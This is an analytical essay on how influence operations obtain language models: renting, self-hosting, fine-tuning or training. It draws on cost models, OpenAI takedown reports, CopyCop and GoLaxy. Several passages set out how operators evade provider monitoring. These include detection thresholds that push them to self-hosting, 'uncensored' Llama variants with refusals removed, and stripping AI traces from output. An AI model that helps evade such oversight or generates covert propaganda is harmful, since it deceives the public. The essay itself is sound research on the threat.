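# Who builds their own language models for influence operations

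## The question posed in 2023 and the cost of building a model

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape the opinions of a target audience. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and a growing number hire companies to do the work. The usual tools are fake social media accounts and websites made to look like independent news outlets. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and wrote directly to members of both groups. A campaign that posts under invented identities is still an influence operation even if everything it posts is true.

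Until recently, propagandists had to pay people to write the text for influence operations. Language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can then produce new text on request, offer a way to avoid paying those wages. A propagandist can use a company's model, take a free one, or build one. These options differ greatly in price and in who can see how the model is being used.

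*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021. Its six authors came from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper lists "critical unknowns", open questions whose answers would change how language models affect influence operations. Two of these were whether states, firms and others would invest heavily in language models, and whether a model engineered for influence would work better than a generic one.

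### Four ways to get a model

Renting means using a company's model through its website or a programming interface. The model stays on the company's servers, so the company can see what customers ask for and close the accounts of those who break its rules. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its main model from 2020, this way.

Self-hosting starts with an open-weight model, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) for anyone to download. The user runs the model on their own or rented servers, where the developer can't see how it is used. In September 2022 the largest open-weight model was BLOOM, which had as many parameters as GPT-3. The Russian company Yandex had also released a smaller one that worked mainly in Russian.

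Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from the forum 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there in three days. Goldstein and colleagues thought any state, and many firms and wealthy individuals, could probably fine-tune a model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a rented model, but the company can still see the work.

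Training from scratch, which builds a new model from raw data, costs the most. The argument was based on 2022 prices, which are now out of date. A leading model then cost at least tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on GPT-3 in 2020, but two years later the company MosaicML matched it for under $500,000.

### Why a state might build one

Under the heading "Willingness to Invest in Generative Models", Goldstein and colleagues separate spending on language models in general from spending on models for propaganda. They argue that general spending can help propagandists even if nobody involved has propaganda in mind. If many governments, companies and very rich individuals build strong models for science or commerce, a propagandist has more chances to get hold of one, legitimately or by theft, and then fine-tune it.

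The extreme case is a determined state that builds a system specifically for influence operations. It would need a great deal of computing power, capable engineers, and data on how people react to posts. Its choice of training data could make the model do things a borrowed one does not. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word. A propagandist could add click-through rates, or another proxy for influence, to the training signal to push the model towards text that sways readers. Experimenters were testing this idea by 2025. The propagandist could also alter the training data so that every mention of some group appears beside false and hostile stories. A summarising tool built on that model might look harmless but slant its summaries. Neither method strictly requires training from scratch, since engagement data, for example, can also be used in fine-tuning.

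Goldstein and colleagues also gave reasons to expect restraint. Models could already write convincing tweet-length posts in 2022. If most campaigns work by sending floods of short posts to people with little attention to spare, a model that can write long, well-argued pages would help propagandists little. Investing in one would also be risky, since it was unclear how feasible some of the engineering would be.

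They were more willing to predict that influence-for-hire firms, which run influence operations for clients or sell them the tools, would benefit. A firm that automates its writing may undercut competitors that don't. Many of these firms also look like ordinary marketing agencies, which gives them a respectable reason to open an account with an AI company. This suggests they would rent access to a model rather than build their own.

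### What a post costs

The 2023 study contains a rough cost comparison, and one of its authors, Micah Musser of CSET, worked the problem out at length that August. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, starts from the price of one short social media post. A person who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L per post. In the alternative, a language model produces drafts and a person reviews them, throwing out the bad ones and lightly editing some of the rest. Each draft costs some of the reviewer's time plus the price of running the model, and the propagandist pays for the rejected drafts as well. A usable post therefore costs

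(w/(αL) + IC) / p

and the human-machine team is cheaper than the human writer whenever this comes to less than w/L. The table gives these symbols and three more that Musser needs later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's values |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage of a writer or reviewer | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
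| IC | Inference cost: the price of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, from 0 to 1 | Varies by case |
| λ | Chance, per draft, that the owner of a rented model detects the misuse | Varies by case |
| P | Cost to the propagandist of each detection | Half an hour to two hours of wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of getting a model, such as fine-tuning or training | Varies by case |

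The wage estimates use Russian figures because those were the ones reporters had found. BuzzFeed News had found advertisements that the Internet Research Agency placed in 2014 and 2015, offering 40,000 roubles a month. Musser converts this to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour, a wide range mainly because the rouble fell sharply in late 2014. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka got a job offer from Cyber Front Z, which appears to have links to the same agency. The job paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour for writing 200 comments a shift. An older BuzzFeed story reported a slower pace of five or six tweets an hour. Over these ranges, a human-written post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

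Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, the team became cheaper than the human writer once about 25% of drafts were usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. Running costs are tiny beside wages, so the team is cheaper roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a person reviews than writes and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Nearly all the uncertainty in the threshold comes from α, which Musser had to take from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. At 75% usable drafts, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million. His headline estimate is that a highly reliable model could save up to 70% of the cost of writing.

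Renting brings the risk of detection. Musser assumes that the model's owner has some chance of catching the propagandist on each draft, and that the propagandist must then spend labour getting round a ban. If human writers were the only alternative, the owner of a model that produces 75% usable drafts would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make renting pointless. If a free open-weight model performs 90% as well as the rented one, a detection rate of around 0.2% is enough to make the propagandist switch, and switching adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. Good monitoring therefore mostly moves propagandists from renting models to downloading them. In *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, a plain-language summary from CSET, Musser suggested that detecting roughly 1% of outputs might be enough to cause that move.

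Musser adds fixed costs to compare fine-tuning with training from scratch. He first assumes that a rented model and a fine-tuned open-weight model both produce 85% usable drafts, and that the fine-tune costs $600, about what Stanford researchers had recently spent to bring an open model to the level of GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning is then cheaper than renting for anyone who needs more than roughly 250,000 posts, though his sensitivity analysis, on nearly the same assumptions, gives 130,000. He next assumes that $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, buys a custom model whose drafts are all usable. The custom model is cheaper than the $600 fine-tune only above about 410 million posts, with a 95% range from 82 million to 1.1 billion.

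Few known operations come near that. In the data that Twitter released on campaigns it had removed between October 2018 and December 2021, the largest totals were about 17 million posts each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, though the releases had long gaps, so the true numbers must be higher. China seems to be an exception, since the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that its government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Musser argues that a diffuse set of officials writes them, so no single office would both pay for the model and collect the savings. A builder also risks losing money if someone releases a free model of similar quality before the savings cover the cost. He concludes that even states with many large campaigns a year are unlikely to gain economically from training custom models.

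The conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 410 million posts. Break-even volume is proportional to the fixed cost, so at MosaicML's price of $500,000 the same calculation gives about 45 million posts, which a very large operation might manage. But cheaper training also helps developers who give their models away, and as free models improve, a custom model adds less.

### A worked example

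An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on that remaining gap. Suppose a human-written post costs $0.44, a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer (α = 5), and each draft costs $0.01 to generate. Generating and reviewing a draft then costs 9.8 cents, of which 8.8 go to the reviewer. If 50% of a free model's drafts are usable, each usable post costs 19.6 cents. A custom model with 90% usable drafts lowers that to 10.9 cents, a saving of about 8.7 cents per post. The custom model pays for itself after a number of posts equal to its price divided by this saving.

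| Usable drafts, free model | Usable drafts, custom model | Saving per post | Price of custom model | Posts needed to pay it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $0.087 | $10 million, from scratch | About 115 million |
| 50% | 90% | $0.087 | $50,000, fine-tuned | About 574,000 |
| 95% | 99% | $0.004 | $10 million, from scratch | About 2.4 billion |
| 95% | 99% | $0.004 | $50,000, fine-tuned | About 12 million |

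The Social Design Agency, a Russian company whose main clients include the presidential administration, claimed 33.9 million comments for January to April 2024, according to leaked internal files described in *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024). At that pace, a $10 million model would pay for itself in a little over a year if the free alternative were poor, and in more than 23 years if it were good. The $50,000 fine-tune would pay for itself in two days in the first case and about six weeks in the second.

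The figure of 33.9 million comments is suspect. The same files list eight "commentators" and one bot farm operator. Using the values above and Musser's midpoint of 15 posts an hour for a writer, about 1,400 people would have to work full time to review enough drafts from the 50% model to yield that many comments. Quotas elsewhere in the files are modest, such as the 400 article comments called for in one project for Germany and France. Either software produced nearly all of the comments without human review, or the agency inflated the count. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 of the agency's documents and found that its best-known campaign, which used copies of real news sites, had less impact than people thought. They also found that the agency used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. The finding about impact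 does not concern the number of comments, but it is a reason to read the agency's claims about itself as advertising.

Most of the saving in the example is reviewers' time, so the case for a custom model changes if nobody checks the drafts. Musser also considers a $4.6 million model good enough to run with no human involvement, and finds that it would cost less than human writers after only 10.7 million posts. But free models may also be good enough to run unsupervised. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examined small open-weight models and concluded that fully automated production is within reach. A custom model therefore has to improve on free models rather than on human writers.

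The $0.44 may also be too high for the cheap end of the trade. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) paid commercial sellers €121 and received 17,442 fake comments, at less than one euro cent each. The comments appeared on non-political test posts and are hardly the same product as arguments from a carefully maintained persona, but a client who will settle for them has very little writing cost left to cut. The sellers also don't look like firms that could finance a model. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit estimated that one Russia-based provider took in about $265,000 between November 2023 and November 2025.

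### What the arithmetic leaves out

Musser counts every usable post as equal, so his equations leave out the benefit of a model that is better at changing minds. A state might pay heavily for such a model, but it would have to improve on a strong baseline. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* that GPT-3, a general-purpose model, produced articles on average at least as persuasive as real propaganda when people edited the prompts and selected the output. By July 2026, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) described current models as able to write persuasive, ready-to-post material in dozens of languages at marginal cost. A builder might also never learn whether the extra money had worked, since propagandists have trouble measuring their effect on opinion.

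Musser's analysis also leaves out secrecy. A company that rents out a model can keep records of what a propagandist asked for, and those records may help investigators trace a campaign. Musser's penalty for detection averages $6.84, which covers a worker's time but not the cost of exposure. Musser also assumes that the propagandist can always open a new account. A government that depends on foreign suppliers might worry more about losing access permanently.

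Both are serious reasons to stop renting a model, but self-hosting an open-weight model addresses them, so they give a propagandist little reason to train one from scratch. A propagandist who self-hosts still depends on whatever models other developers choose to publish. Musser mentions research on watermarks (hidden signatures in a model's output) that would survive fine-tuning and let investigators identify the model behind a text. In 2023 nobody knew whether these would work. If they did, a propagandist would have a reason to avoid other people's models altogether.

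Musser's equations favour a fine-tuned open-weight model even for fairly small campaigns, but he also doubted that propagandists would follow them, thinking they might choose whatever was easiest to use. By April 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal messages, apparently because their operators had rented the most convenient model and had not read its output.

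## 2023 and 2024: most known campaigns rent commercial models

Anyone could find ChatGPT's refusal messages by searching Twitter. A company that rents out a model has better evidence, because it can compare what a customer generated with what later appears online. OpenAI first published such evidence about influence operations in May 2024. By then, independent researchers were following a Russian-linked news site that had apparently started using one of OpenAI's models in autumn 2023.

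### What OpenAI found among its customers

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covers five operations whose accounts the company had closed in the previous three months. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) covers a sixth, which Microsoft calls Storm-2035 and whose accounts OpenAI closed in August. OpenAI rated none of the six above category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Category 1 means activity on one platform that outsiders do not pick up, and category 2 means the same on several platforms. Category 6, the highest, is for operations that affect policy or lead to violence.

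| Operation | Origin | Uses of OpenAI's models | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Fixing code for automatic posting on Telegram; political comments in Russian and English | Very few likes or replies (category 1) |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; Facebook posts | On the site 9GAG, typically 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from its own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes (category 2) |
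| Spamouflage | China | Articles and comments, largely in Chinese; summaries of social media posts; fixing website code | In some cases, no views except those of OpenAI's investigators (category 2) |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and proofreading articles in English and French; headlines and website tags | 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki (category 2) |
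| STOIC | Israel | Articles, comments and biographies for fake accounts | Little or none outside its own accounts (category 2) |
| Storm-2035 | Iran | Articles for five fake news sites; comments in English and Spanish | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts (low end of category 2) |

According to a notice published alongside OpenAI's May report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the first five operations used the models to produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have produced alone. Some operators also used the models to fake replies to their own posts. In April 2024, Spamouflage posted an attack on the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and then ten replies to it from other accounts, all of them generated, but no real account joined in.

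Renting was harder from Russia, which OpenAI doesn't serve. One group of accounts in Doppelganger, the Social Design Agency's campaign of copied news sites, reached OpenAI's models through a service linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic. The service existed to get Russian users around OpenAI's country restrictions, and OpenAI cut it off. The models also refused some requests, including Doppelganger's requests for cartoons of European politicians.

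STOIC, a political campaign management firm, fits the 2023 prediction that influence-for-hire firms would rent commercial models. Its accounts covered the Gaza war, Muslims in Canada, Qatari investment in the United States, an Israeli trade union federation and the Indian elections. This mix might reflect several clients, but OpenAI names none. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts tied to STOIC, and the Instagram accounts together had only about 2,000 followers, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

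Storm-2035 ran about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as American progressives and others as conservatives. Its operators produced some comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other users' posts. They also posted about fashion and beauty, perhaps to look like ordinary people. The operation returned after the ban, and OpenAI banned it again in June 2025 (OpenAI, *STORM-2035*, 2025). This supports Musser's assumption that a banned propagandist can usually open another account.

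### What a model's owner cannot see

All six operations rented a model, but OpenAI could not have reported them otherwise, because a company sees only the users of its own models. Its reports are therefore good evidence that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and commercial operators rented models, though they don't show how many others were self-hosting.

The same problem arises inside a single campaign. OpenAI judged that its models had produced only a minority of Spamouflage's output. It attributed much of the rest to human writers, partly because the English was clumsy. Fluent text from another developer's model would have been harder to classify. OpenAI's later report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

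The finding of low engagement has weaknesses. Meta and X had already removed many of STOIC's accounts, so the remaining engagement counts were incomplete. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its products made little difference, although Meta's figures for STOIC support the same conclusion. And OpenAI may have caught only the clumsier operators. For example, Bad Grammar posted the model's refusals on Telegram, and the Iranian site published part of a model's reply as website tags.

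Mistakes like these also let outsiders identify a model without help from the company that owns it, which is how researchers learned which model DCWeekly was using.

### DCWeekly before and after

DCWeekly posed as an American news site, with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. John Mark Dougan, a US citizen who had fled to Russia in 2016, ran the site. Most of its articles seem to have been filler that made it look genuine, so that it could also carry invented stories, many about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

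Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, treated DCWeekly as a natural experiment. They had downloaded almost the whole site before it was exposed, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied articles, largely from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. From that day the wording was new, but many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere the same day, mainly by Fox News and Russian state media.

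One of the new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The notice is imperfect evidence of the exact version, because a model's output sometimes names the wrong model. Other leaked text showed that the operators' instructions called for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The operators also had the model score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

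Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slump as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect.

To measure breadth, they used a statistical model that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

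where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as it spreads across more of them. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. But this is an average of scores for single articles. A site could publish one-topic articles on every subject under the sun and still score zero, so the rise is weak evidence that DCWeekly as a whole covered more ground. The wider range of sources is better evidence.

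The articles' subjects also changed. A separate classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October might explain some of the increase, but a sizeable increase remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended the change or it was a side effect of the new method.

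In the last part of the study, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. The analysis included 880 respondents, who rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in credibility (0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.513). With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

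Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed in September 2023, and they had no figures for its costs. Musser's equations compare a model with paid writers, but DCWeekly had been copying its articles, which costs almost nothing. Its operators were paying for two things that Musser's calculation leaves out, and a rented general-purpose model provided both: text that a search engine would not trace to another site, and the ability to put their own slant on mainstream news.

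### CopyCop

The operation continued after it was exposed, and within months similar sites appeared under names such as the Miami Chronicle and the Boston Times. The security company Recorded Future named the network CopyCop and described it in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (9 May 2024). Dougan had already said he owned several of the new sites, but denied they were part of a Russian influence operation. Recorded Future thought the network was very likely run from Russia, and considered support or oversight from the Russian government a realistic possibility.

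The analysts linked twelve CopyCop sites through shared security certificates and a shared visitor-counting tool. Excluding DCWeekly, the network had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, apparently on an automatic hourly schedule. On one British-themed site, more than 90 articles still contained the operators' instruction to rewrite French news from a conservative position hostile to President Macron's policies. Recorded Future concluded that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models. OpenAI published five case studies three weeks later but did not include CopyCop, so its public list probably did not cover every campaign that used its own models.

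CopyCop published fewer human-written stories than generated ones, but the stories that spread widely were written by people. One falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a residence of King Charles, and a single social media post sharing it got more than 250,000 views in a day. Accounts tied to Doppelganger and to Russian embassies helped spread the story.

The operators set up another 120 websites, nearly all of them registered between 10 and 12 May, right after the report came out. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) counted 1,041 fake journalists on them, almost all in sets of ten per site. The operators had moved most of the new sites to servers in the United States and stopped using the visitor-counting tool that had exposed them, so they lost detailed information about their readers. They also left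 fewer traces of AI in the text, which makes it harder for outsiders to identify the model. By early June the generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media, except for those on one new French-language site. That site also carried a story, probably written by a human, about an invented student dying in police custody. The accompanying video had more than 13,000 views.

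### What the GRU paid for

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, and on its director, Valery Korovin. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the centre worked directly with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and used generative AI to produce disinformation about the 2024 US election. The GRU gave money to the centre and to a network of helpers based in the United States for three purposes:

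- building and maintaining a server for the centre's AI tools
- maintaining at least 100 websites
- contributing to the rent of the apartment that housed the server

This appears to be the earliest public record of a state paying for AI equipment that an influence operation itself controlled. The Treasury says the centre wanted its own equipment to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its work. Musser's equations do not include this risk.

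But buying a server is very different from training a model, and the Treasury does not name a model or give a sum. The tools might have included downloaded language models, image generators or software that sent requests to a rented model. The contribution to the rent suggests a modest budget. Such a server could run Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta that CopyCop later used, although the Treasury does not mention CopyCop or Dougan. The link to Dougan comes from an analyst quoted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), who said that the centre had directed operations "in conjunction with John Mark Dougan". The sanctions notice is also a government accusation, published without the underlying evidence.

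### China's openly built models

While covert operators were renting commercial models, Chinese state-linked organisations were openly adapting and building language models. Their papers show what a serious investment involved in 2023.

*MediaGPT* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model for Chinese newsrooms. The researchers worked at a state laboratory for media technology, and most had addresses at Xinhua, the state news agency. They started with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, added Chinese vocabulary and trained it further on about 250 gigabytes of text. The text came from influential Chinese outlets, going back to about 2000, and from English-language outlets with official backing. They then fine-tuned the model on more than 80 kinds of newsroom task, such as writing commentary on a set theme, summarising articles, suggesting headlines and rewriting formal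 news for social media. One example is a request for a commentary, in Xinhua's style, on excessive packaging for holiday rice dumplings.

A dozen journalists and editors ranked MediaGPT's answers against those of other models without knowing which was which. MediaGPT beat ChatGPT in 55.2% of comparisons and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 62.7%. The published percentages fit a set of 67 questions, which would make the result against ChatGPT 37 to 30, a margin that chance could easily produce. The evaluators also complained that ERNIE Bot sometimes avoided sensitive political topics, which is a practical reason for a state news agency to want its own model. The test covered professional style, and nobody measured whether MediaGPT changed readers' opinions.

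Wenge, a company founded by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained a model with 30 billion parameters from scratch with the Academy's Institute of Automation. Two of Wenge's earlier models from 2023 were adaptations of BLOOM and Llama 2, according to the list in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025). *YAYI 2* (Luo, Kong and colleagues, December 2023) describes how the new model was made. The developers collected 240 terabytes of raw text, kept 10.6 terabytes after cleaning, and trained the model on 2.65 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 41.5% of the text was Chinese. Alongside books, code, news and social media, they included specialist material on finance, tax, traditional Chinese medicine, "media and publicity" and "public opinion". "Publicity" is the usual official translation of the Chinese word for propaganda. They describe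 using the model for general business tasks in finance, media, law and healthcare, and they released it openly.

Luo and colleagues don't say what YAYI 2 cost to train, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They used more than 1,000 graphics processors, each handling about 600 tokens a second, so 2.65 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $2.5 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. If YAYI 2 had been built only to write propaganda, it would have to produce roughly 220 million posts to break even against a cheap fine-tune, by Musser's method. Wenge could instead spread the cost across paying customers.

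Those customers include propagandists, at least overt ones. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reports that Wenge claims to provide long-term services to the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, the Ministry of Public Security, Xinhua and People's Daily. Wenge also sells software that monitors foreign opinion in 42 languages, and AI presenters that read out whatever a user types. The company said it had assets of 1 billion yuan ($140 million) in August 2023, and its shareholders include state-owned funds. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes it as one of many firms that monitor online opinion, mostly inside China, for government bodies.

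No public evidence ties MediaGPT or YAYI 2 to a covert campaign. Investigators found AI-generated videos on Western platforms that attacked Taiwan's president before the island's January 2024 election, but China Media Project notes that they did not directly implicate Wenge. Wenge's client list is also inconclusive. It includes the Ministry of Public Security, and the FBI has attributed some of Spamouflage's activity to a unit of that ministry, but in April 2024 Spamouflage's operators were still using OpenAI's models to write their comments.

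## 2025: downloaded models and the GoLaxy documents

Unlike Spamouflage, CopyCop seems to have stopped renting access to language models. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, published on 17 September 2025, Recorded Future concluded that the network was generating its articles with open-weight models on its own servers. The company thought CopyCop was probably using two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8b that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests.

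### How analysts identified CopyCop's models

On 19 February 2025 a fake American news site published an article that included a model's reply to its operators. The reply gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The Meta model's actual cutoff is March 2023, so the match is only approximate, and models often get this date wrong.

John Mark Dougan, who very likely runs the sites, supplied better evidence. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. In June he told French television that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. A login page for similar software had appeared in March on a website linked to him.

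Recorded Future considered it "very likely" that CopyCop was self-hosting modified models. Its analysts were less sure which ones, and their wording varies between "likely" and "potentially". They picked these two as the most popular modified versions of the model that best fitted Dougan's description. They did not report that he completed the fine-tuning he wanted, so the known modifications were made by people unconnected to him, who released them for free.

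Dougan gave a political reason for leaving rented models. He complained that Western models were poor at amplifying Russian news, and he wanted one trained "from the Russian perspective". Hosting his own model also kept foreign companies from monitoring or banning him, and the GRU had already helped pay for a server.

The analysts thought the modified models followed instructions less reliably, which led to more mistakes in the published text. One "exclusive" about planned Russian strikes on Ukraine ended with a model-generated note calling the rewrite objective and factual. But CopyCop had published similar leftover text when it used OpenAI's models, so careless operators may be as much to blame.

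The network kept growing after the switch. It set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, including at least 141 that posed as French news outlets, and added pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Most of the sites were little used. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The rest republished rewritten news.

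The invented stories regularly reached categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, whereas OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its May 2024 report above category 2. Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise probably prepared the invented stories themselves, often with faked videos. They needed a language model mostly for filler, and a small free one was good enough.

### GoLaxy and the leaked documents

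GoLaxy, a Beijing company, sells software that monitors public opinion. It grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and was selling a monitoring system by 2009, according to Ohlberg. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists the institute's investment arm and Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company, among GoLaxy's owners.

In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to Brett Goldstein, a special adviser at Vanderbilt University (not the Josh Goldstein who led the 2023 study). The link led to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, and he pasted parts into a language model to find out what they were. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. The university now hosts the archive, which Goldstein and Benson opened to the public in *The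 GoLaxy Documents*.

A disgruntled employee apparently leaked the files, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most are undated, and most of the rest are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

The central product is GoPro, which GoLaxy calls a "Smart Propaganda System". The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab analysed slides that GoLaxy seems to have prepared for senior figures at the Academy. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises that analysis. In the slides, GoPro has four steps:

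1. **Monitoring.** The software gathers political news and posts from many platforms, measures which topics are rising, and tracks the political stance of major outlets and accounts.
2. **Choosing targets.** It looks for the people who matter most in a debate. GoLaxy claimed to have narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.
3. **Writing.** AI tools draft text, rewrite it in different styles and produce longer pieces for particular audiences.
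4. **Distribution.** Staff use a central dashboard to run hundreds of fake accounts, which post, comment and repost automatically.

GoLaxy also compiled profiles. Its Taiwan database held about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island, and files on 170 politicians. The New York Times reported that its US profiles covered 117 current and former members of Congress, more than 2,000 other political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. Every member of Congress named in the files was a Republican.

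Other accounts differ on who the 117 are. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) calls them sitting lawmakers, while The Online Citizen refers to all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. Someone may have confused a count of 117 people with the 117th Congress.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election work. It described itself as independent of the government and said its products relied mainly on open-source data. The documents contradict that description. Doublethink Lab traced the household records to closed databases, and the client list includes the government's Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. Former US officials told The New York Times that American intelligence had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese security agencies. The company began removing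 references to such work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

### What GoLaxy was running and what it was selling

In a 2025 essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, Brett Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was already conducting AI-driven influence operations. The files contain evidence of influence campaigns, but much less evidence that AI was running them.

| Activity | Evidence | Status |
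|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Taiwan's election campaign | A weekly report covering 634,448 online items | Running by late 2023 |
| Playing down opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law | GoLaxy's own account | Claimed; effect unknown |
| Promoting Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy | GoLaxy's account of using fake Facebook profiles | Apparently carried out, with little effect |
| Exploiting divisions in Taiwan, December 2023 | Recommended messages for GoLaxy or others to spread | Advice written; use unknown |
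| At least 100 virtual personas that converse in three languages | A project outline | Planned |
| GoPro writing and posting without staff | GoLaxy's sales claims | Unconfirmed |
| A campaign inside the United States | Former US officials saw no sign of one | None known |

Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Part of the evidence was that the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg reports that the accounts researchers found were at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing in April 2026.

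GoLaxy's staff wrote that it was hard to create believable accounts that Western platforms would not detect. Their solution was to make each persona behave like one person, with its own device and regular habits, which takes more work per account. They also complained of limited funds, and a better language model would not have solved either problem.

### Which model GoLaxy used

Brett Goldstein told The Register's Iain Thomson that some of the documents refer to GoLaxy using DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. DeepSeek released its first model in November 2023, so the GoLaxy files from 2020 and 2022 must describe systems built without it.

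The clearest evidence comes from GoLaxy's public statements. The company said on its website that its public platform had begun using DeepSeek, and it claimed that this improved its opinion monitoring. Neither statement shows that GoLaxy used DeepSeek to write posts for fake accounts. GoLaxy could have downloaded the model or rented it from DeepSeek, and no published account establishes which it did.

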